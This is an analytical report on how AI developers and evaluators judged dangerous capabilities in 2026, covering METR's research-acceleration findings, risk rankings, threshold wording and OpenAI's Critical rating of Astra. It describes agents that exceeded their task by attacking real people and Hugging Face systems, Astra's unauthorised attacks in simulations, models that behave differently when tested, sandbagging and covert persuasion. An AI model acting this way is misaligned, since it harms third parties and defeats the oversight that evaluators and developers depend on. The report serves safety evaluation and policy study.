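If AI doubles the amount of research labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast, so the extra labour alone would have produced only 46% of that speed-up. The split between labour and compute matters for policy because it suggests that limits on research compute could slow the acceleration. It matters less for judging danger, since better models would arrive just as soon whatever the split.

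### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubled progress implies a much larger change in how fast people at Anthropic work. Cotra is on METR's staff but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
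2. Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to increase by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour over time. Cotra's rough estimate for today is about 10 times.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which fits. But METR (2026) had found in May that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and wording, and partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. If research compute also grew faster, as Tadepalli argues, the researchers would need a much smaller gain.

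Cotra and Mowshowitz observe that a naive extrapolation leads to extremely capable systems within about a year. This assumes that each speed-up feeds into the next without another input becoming a bottleneck. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no such bottleneck. But Anthropic redacted the details of the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

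### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts.

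Because of the redactions, readers have to take the 80% figure almost entirely on trust, though they can compare the claim of faster progress with the benchmark results. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, and that one METR team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the process and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

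METR published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, including its judgment that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration at the time. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

Despite the acceleration, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could come soon. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. The gains were measured on tasks that a program or another model can grade, so progress on messier work may be slower.

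Better public data would settle some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to what its own risk assessors have. The compute figures could help test Tadepalli's explanation if they separate experiments from final training runs.

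### Autonomy, situational awareness and conflicting goals

A model with autonomy, situational awareness and a goal that conflicts with its operator's could behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Situational awareness therefore makes the system more dangerous and the evidence about it less reliable. If the model needed a person to carry out each step, that person would have many chances to notice the conflict. A model that acts alone but can't tell when someone is watching would probably reveal the conflict during testing, and the developer could try to correct it.

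Current models clearly have the first two to some degree, but there is much less evidence that they have lasting goals of their own. The agents that acted against real people in July 2026 were trying to finish the task AISI had set. Their actions show poor restraint, but a hidden purpose isn't needed to explain them. One agent's invitation to others and the later reuse of its accounts were a crude version of the cooperation on the 2023 list.

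According to the UK government's paper, a catastrophe would also require the system to control something with a large impact, such as weapons or finance, and to defeat people's attempts to stop it. The ability to copy itself might help, but the models tested in RepliBench couldn't complete all the required stages, and those tests are now old.

People could also give a system that control without it having to seize it. The same paper describes a future in which people gradually hand critical systems to AI until they can't manage without it. An organisation that gives an agent broad access to save staff time removes one of the obstacles to AI control.

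It is hard to say how many people could cause this harm, because nobody has to intend it. Any company that runs such a system and gives it too much access could cause it by accident. The developer is best placed to prevent it.

### Persuasion, memory of the user and scale

An AI system could hold millions of conversations at once and, in principle, use what it remembers about each person to choose its arguments, whereas a good human persuader can talk to only a few people at a time and soon forgets most of what they said. At least 700 million people already use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues.

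Two studies from 2026 point in different directions. One, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Because participants gave money, polite agreement on a questionnaire can't fully explain the donation result.

In November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

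The findings are compatible if persuasion works best when someone sets out to discuss the subject. A chatbot that tries to influence users only when an economic policy comes up may get few chances and have to be subtle. The covert experiment comes closer to this combination because it tests influence over weeks of ordinary use. In that experiment, repeated contact didn't make a persuasive model much more persuasive.

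If a chatbot with 10 million users moved opinion by 1 percentage point, it would sway about 100,000 people, enough to change the result of a close election. But only the chatbot's operator, or someone who had taken control of it, could run such a campaign. Outsiders would first have to get people to talk to their system, and then persuade them openly. Competing campaigns with similar tools might also cancel each other out.

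Neither study can show whether an effect would last for years or whether a model that deliberately built a relationship would do better. Trials in which the same model argues with and without detailed personal memory would fill the most important gap in the evidence.

### Why capability may not lead to harm

Sceptics argue that evaluators pay too much attention to the model. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A very capable system has little power if people restrict what it can reach.

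To cause harm, an attacker usually needs access, materials and a failure of defences as well as ability. Suppose a capable model provides the ability, but the attacker has only a one in ten chance of meeting each of the other three requirements. If those chances are independent, the attack succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts. Reducing one of them to one in 100 would cut that to once in 10,000, without any change to the model.

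Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to put many defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

The gap between models' scores on virology questions and novices' results in the laboratory supports the sceptics. The UK government's paper also reported that many experts thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to one. Some worried that focusing on it would distract from harms that were already certain.

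A success rate of one in 1,000 is still concerning if attackers make 10,000 attempts, because they should then expect about ten successes. A model's abilities can also help it get past obstacles. A model that can hack may gain access that nobody gave it, and one that can deceive people may obtain materials it shouldn't have. Organisations also choose to give agents access because agents aren't very useful without it.

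Risky capabilities could also outpace countermeasures if they develop quickly, as the 2023 paper warned. Hospitals and water companies can take years to replace old software, and new rules for suppliers of biological materials take time too. If METR is right about Anthropic, defenders now have less time to prepare for each new level of ability than they had two years ago.

The sceptics' argument is strongest for biology, where physical obstacles remain, and for loss of control, where a system would need power over something important. It is weakest for hacking, because a model can use its own skill to gain access. For persuasion, the covert experiment supports their argument, but the donations count against it.

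### Ranking the five

The order depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Someone who cared only about the worst case would put biology or conflicting goals first. The ranking below gives most weight to how few obstacles remain between current models and serious harm. AI research comes second, although its effects are indirect, because faster progress could weaken the obstacles to the other four.

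| Rank and combination | Severity | Who could cause it | Abilities already present | What still blocks it | How firm the placing is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hacking, planning and autonomy | High, mainly through many attacks at once | Potentially many people | Nearly all, shown together in simulation | Alert defenders, getting in from outside, model safeguards | Fairly firm, though the main test had no defenders |
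| 2. Research skill and autonomy | Indirect, but could increase every other danger | A few companies with enough computing power | Most, but people still lead the most important work | Research judgement, and perhaps limits on compute | Moderate; it would fall if the speed-up doesn't extend beyond well-specified tasks |
| 3. Biological knowledge, accuracy and guidance | Extreme | Few today, perhaps many later | Knowledge is strong, but help with laboratory work is unproven | Manual skill, materials, joining the stages, model safeguards | Moderate; a clearly positive trial with current models could move it to first |
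| 4. Autonomy, situational awareness and conflicting goals | Extreme | Developers and operators, probably by accident | The first two, with little evidence of lasting conflicting goals | Human oversight and limited access to critical systems | Weak, because the model might hide the evidence |
| 5. Persuasion, memory and scale | Moderate to high, mostly political | Chatbot operators covertly, many people openly | Persuasion and scale, but not a clear benefit from memory | Getting people's attention, rival campaigns | Moderate, since it rests mainly on two recent studies |

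## Deciding whether a danger threshold has been crossed

Most leading developers use capability thresholds to decide what to do about a particular model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the developer identifies a risk, sets a threshold, tests the model against it, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm.

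Most thresholds are descriptions of what a model could do, not test scores, so someone has to judge whether the results fit the description.

### How three developers word their thresholds

The table paraphrases version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks with other companies' policies. Anthropic calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

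| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | No threshold in this policy | **High:** automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. **Critical:** exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
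| Biology and chemistry | **CB-1:** significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. **CB-2:** can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon | **High:** helps novices create known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel one without human help when connected to equipment | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
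| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | **High:** equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. **Critical:** fully automates AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or could fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI |

Crossing a threshold has different consequences at different companies. At OpenAI, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company will do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic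 doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. Crossing a threshold therefore no longer obliges it to pause. Anthropic argues, perhaps rightly, that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while Google DeepMind's biology threshold uses a baseline without generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because if a developer compared each model only with the previous one, its models could become dangerous through many small improvements without crossing a threshold.

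In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, though he understood the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic covers them in a separate framework that it wrote to comply with California law.

All three companies set thresholds one domain at a time. A model that was moderately good at hacking, biology and autonomous work, but fell just short in each, would not cross any of the thresholds in the table. Some thresholds combine abilities within a domain. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber requires a model to find flaws, exploit them and work without help, and Google DeepMind defines each threshold as the minimum set of capabilities needed for a particular route to severe harm. Anthropic also has a threshold for misaligned AI, which covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have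 access to sensitive assets, and that can act autonomously and deceptively.

Companies can also change their thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold, saying the change would better track the threat. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but judged that it hadn't crossed CB-2. The model might have crossed the threshold under the old wording. Mowshowitz objects that the new wording leaves out every kind of help except replacing an expert.

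### Ruling a capability out or in

Evaluators usually start with cheap tests of knowledge or single skills, which are most informative when the model fails. If an attack requires an ability that the model lacks and the attacker can't get elsewhere, one well-run test can rule the model out as a danger. A pass is less informative because many harmless models pass too. In expensive tests of whole tasks, a pass is more informative than a failure, because few harmless models pass but a dangerous one might fail for lack of time or attempts.

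Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the cheap test 95% of the time and the expensive one 60% of the time, while a harmless model would pass them 60% and 5% of the time. These rates are invented, but they show the difference:

| Test | Chance the model is dangerous after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 40% | 5% |
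| Expensive | 84% | 15% |

In the grey area, the model has passed the cheap tests but hasn't clearly passed an expensive one. The right decision then depends on the cost of each mistake. If safeguards that would prevent the harm cost C, and the harm would cost L, the developer should apply them when:

chance that the model is dangerous > C / L

If the harm would cost 50 times as much as the safeguards, a 2% chance is enough to justify them. Every figure in the table is higher, including the 5% after a failed cheap test. A developer can therefore believe a model is probably safe and still have good reason to treat it as dangerous.

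Anthropic treats its recent models as if they cross the CB-1 threshold because it finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether they do. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold at the time, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

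METR reviewed a related Anthropic risk report in May. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the report didn't give enough evidence to establish this. METR relied partly on its own tests and partly on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That absence was fairly persuasive after months of public use, but a developer doesn't have that kind of evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

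A threshold can be hard to apply even when it includes a number. Anthropic's AI research threshold includes a doubled rate of progress, meaning two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, normal progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9 each year, so a doubled rate would be equivalent to multiplying it by 81. METR's main benchmark estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the earlier rate, just short of double. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold, but Mowshowitz disagreed, citing METR's findings.

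The policy also requires the rate to be double the fastest progress Anthropic saw over an extended period before AI contributed significantly, and automation must be a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic could use these conditions to argue that the threshold has not been crossed. But the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so an estimate this close to two is hard to treat as clearly below the threshold.

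### The safety case from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, developers can argue that the model lacks dangerous capabilities (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them (control), or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment).

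An inability argument depends on four premises:

1. The threat model covers every realistic route to the harm.
2. Each route requires an ability that the evaluators tested and that the attacker couldn't get from another source.
3. The model failed those tests although the evaluators tried at least as hard as an attacker would, and it wasn't sandbagging.
4. The result will hold until the next test, despite better scaffolds or further training.

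If the four premises are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, there is only an 81% chance that all four are true. The argument is still attractive because a model that can't help with an attack needs no safeguards against it.

Once a model passes the component tests, the third premise fails. The developer can then argue that the model has the separate skills but can't combine them to complete a whole task. This is a weaker argument, because whole-task tests are expensive, evaluators run them fewer times, and the conclusion often depends on experts' opinions of why the model failed.

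If the model passes the whole task too, the developer has to rely on safeguards or on evidence about the model's behaviour. Anthropic's policy describes this change for misaligned AI. An early safety case can rely heavily on what the model can't do, but later ones will probably need monitoring, restrictions on what the model can access, and evidence that it doesn't tend to deceive people.

Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching protections are in place. That makes sense for misuse by ordinary customers, but the capability finding still matters if someone steals the model.

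### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI acted without first confirming that its model Astra had Critical cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule it out. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

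On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The hacking benchmark ExploitBench uses published flaws that might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

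In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

These results come close to OpenAI's first condition for Critical, but they don't clearly meet it. The condition requires success against "many" hardened systems without human intervention. The published examples cover only a few systems, and OpenAI doesn't make clear how much the experts steered the model.

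AISI said its later results on Zero Energy supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. These results bear more directly on the second condition because the agents began with only a goal, but the agents also had a head start and faced no defenders, which weakens that support. Irregular's less impressive results on "fully hardened" targets also count against the rating, depending on how hardened a target has to be.

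The rating was still the right decision. A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, and the evidence on each supports the rating. If OpenAI was wrong, the main harm is extra delay and inconvenience for legitimate users.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September despite its Critical rating, after judging that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The safeguards had to protect against both malicious users and harmful actions the model might take by itself.

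For the second danger, OpenAI built a test based on an incident in which agents taking a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol went after decoy targets in 56% of the simulated runs, and Astra never did. In AISI's September simulations, however, Astra attempted more unauthorised attacks than OpenAI's earlier models. The results may differ because the scenarios did, or because Astra recognised OpenAI's decoys. Either way, OpenAI's result alone is weak evidence that Astra will stay within its limits.

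### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on biology and hacking, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In biology, the main question was whether the model had crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

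Part of the evidence came from exercises in which people had 16 hours to produce a research plan with the model's help. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Mowshowitz quotes the results from Anthropic's system card:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants who said they couldn't have finished in time without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
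| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

Fifteen eight-hour working days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times as long as the participants had. For Opus 5.5, the multiple is about four. But these figures are based on opinions about what people could have done without the model, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who didn't have it. The low feasibility scores also suggest that the model mostly helped people write flawed plans faster. The model cited papers with only superficial relevance and overestimated how novel small variations were. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed CB-2.

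Whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on the threshold's exact wording, as tests of the previous model, Mythos 5.1, show. Anthropic gave five teams access to the model and asked them to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With the model's help, the generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise, but the CB-2 threshold concerns a much smaller group, the world's leading specialists.

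In separate red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which indicates that it saved them meaningful time. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4, the score for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. In an outside review of that decision, MCNAIR pointed out that it rested mostly on the model's failures in exercises like these.

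Mowshowitz accepted the decision but doubted that this method would give advance warning of a step change. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' current weaknesses.

His doubt is well founded. The models already do well on knowledge and speed, and their main remaining weakness is judgement. If a new model or a better scaffold fixed that, success on the whole task could rise suddenly, in a way that could not be predicted from a series of modest improvements. Anthropic would probably see the change when it tested the new model, but only if the participants used the model to its full ability. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, teams reported significant problems with the product and its tools, which could hide an improvement.

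Anthropic admits in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also put extra restrictions on Mythos 5.1's help with research that could serve both medicine and weapons, even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. These restrictions would reduce the damage if Anthropic discovered late that the model had crossed that threshold, but they offer little protection if someone steals the model or a vetted user turns out to be malicious.

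### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Under the Act's timetable, those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice. Measure 4.1 of the Code, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's framework has no cyber level above Critical, so a signatory in its position would need to define a new one.

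California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses where to set them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in the most urgent cases.

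Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. It scored 12 companies' 2025 frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Many of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including pausing development. Commitments this vague are hard to violate, so the law gives developers some reason to avoid precise ones.

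### What a report must contain

Outsiders can't check a threshold decision without the details of the tests. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks, including how they ran each test and how the results informed their decisions. Much of the same information is necessary for cyber ranges and trials with people:

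| What to report | Why it matters | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The result may not apply to the released model | Anthropic ran most of its human-led biology tests of Mythos 5.1 on an earlier version without safeguards |
| Elicitation | A failure may reflect the setup | That version still occasionally refused or underperformed |
| Budget | More time or tokens might change the result | The Mythos 5.2 participants had 16 hours |
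| Baselines | A score means little without a comparison | An RNA design test compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 skilled people |
| Number of runs | A few runs leave wide uncertainty | AISI ran each Astra model 12 times on Zero Energy |
| Failures and disagreements | An average can hide them | Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0 |
| Who could redact or edit | The strongest evidence may be missing | Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of its AI research |

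Developers should also keep a record of later changes. The dated log in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows that the company updated some of its alignment evaluations on 22 September, nearly three weeks after release. Readers can therefore tell that the new results played no part in the decision to release the model.

A report is also more convincing if the developer wrote down before testing which result would have led to the opposite decision. Otherwise, the developer can reinterpret the threshold as slightly higher after seeing the score.
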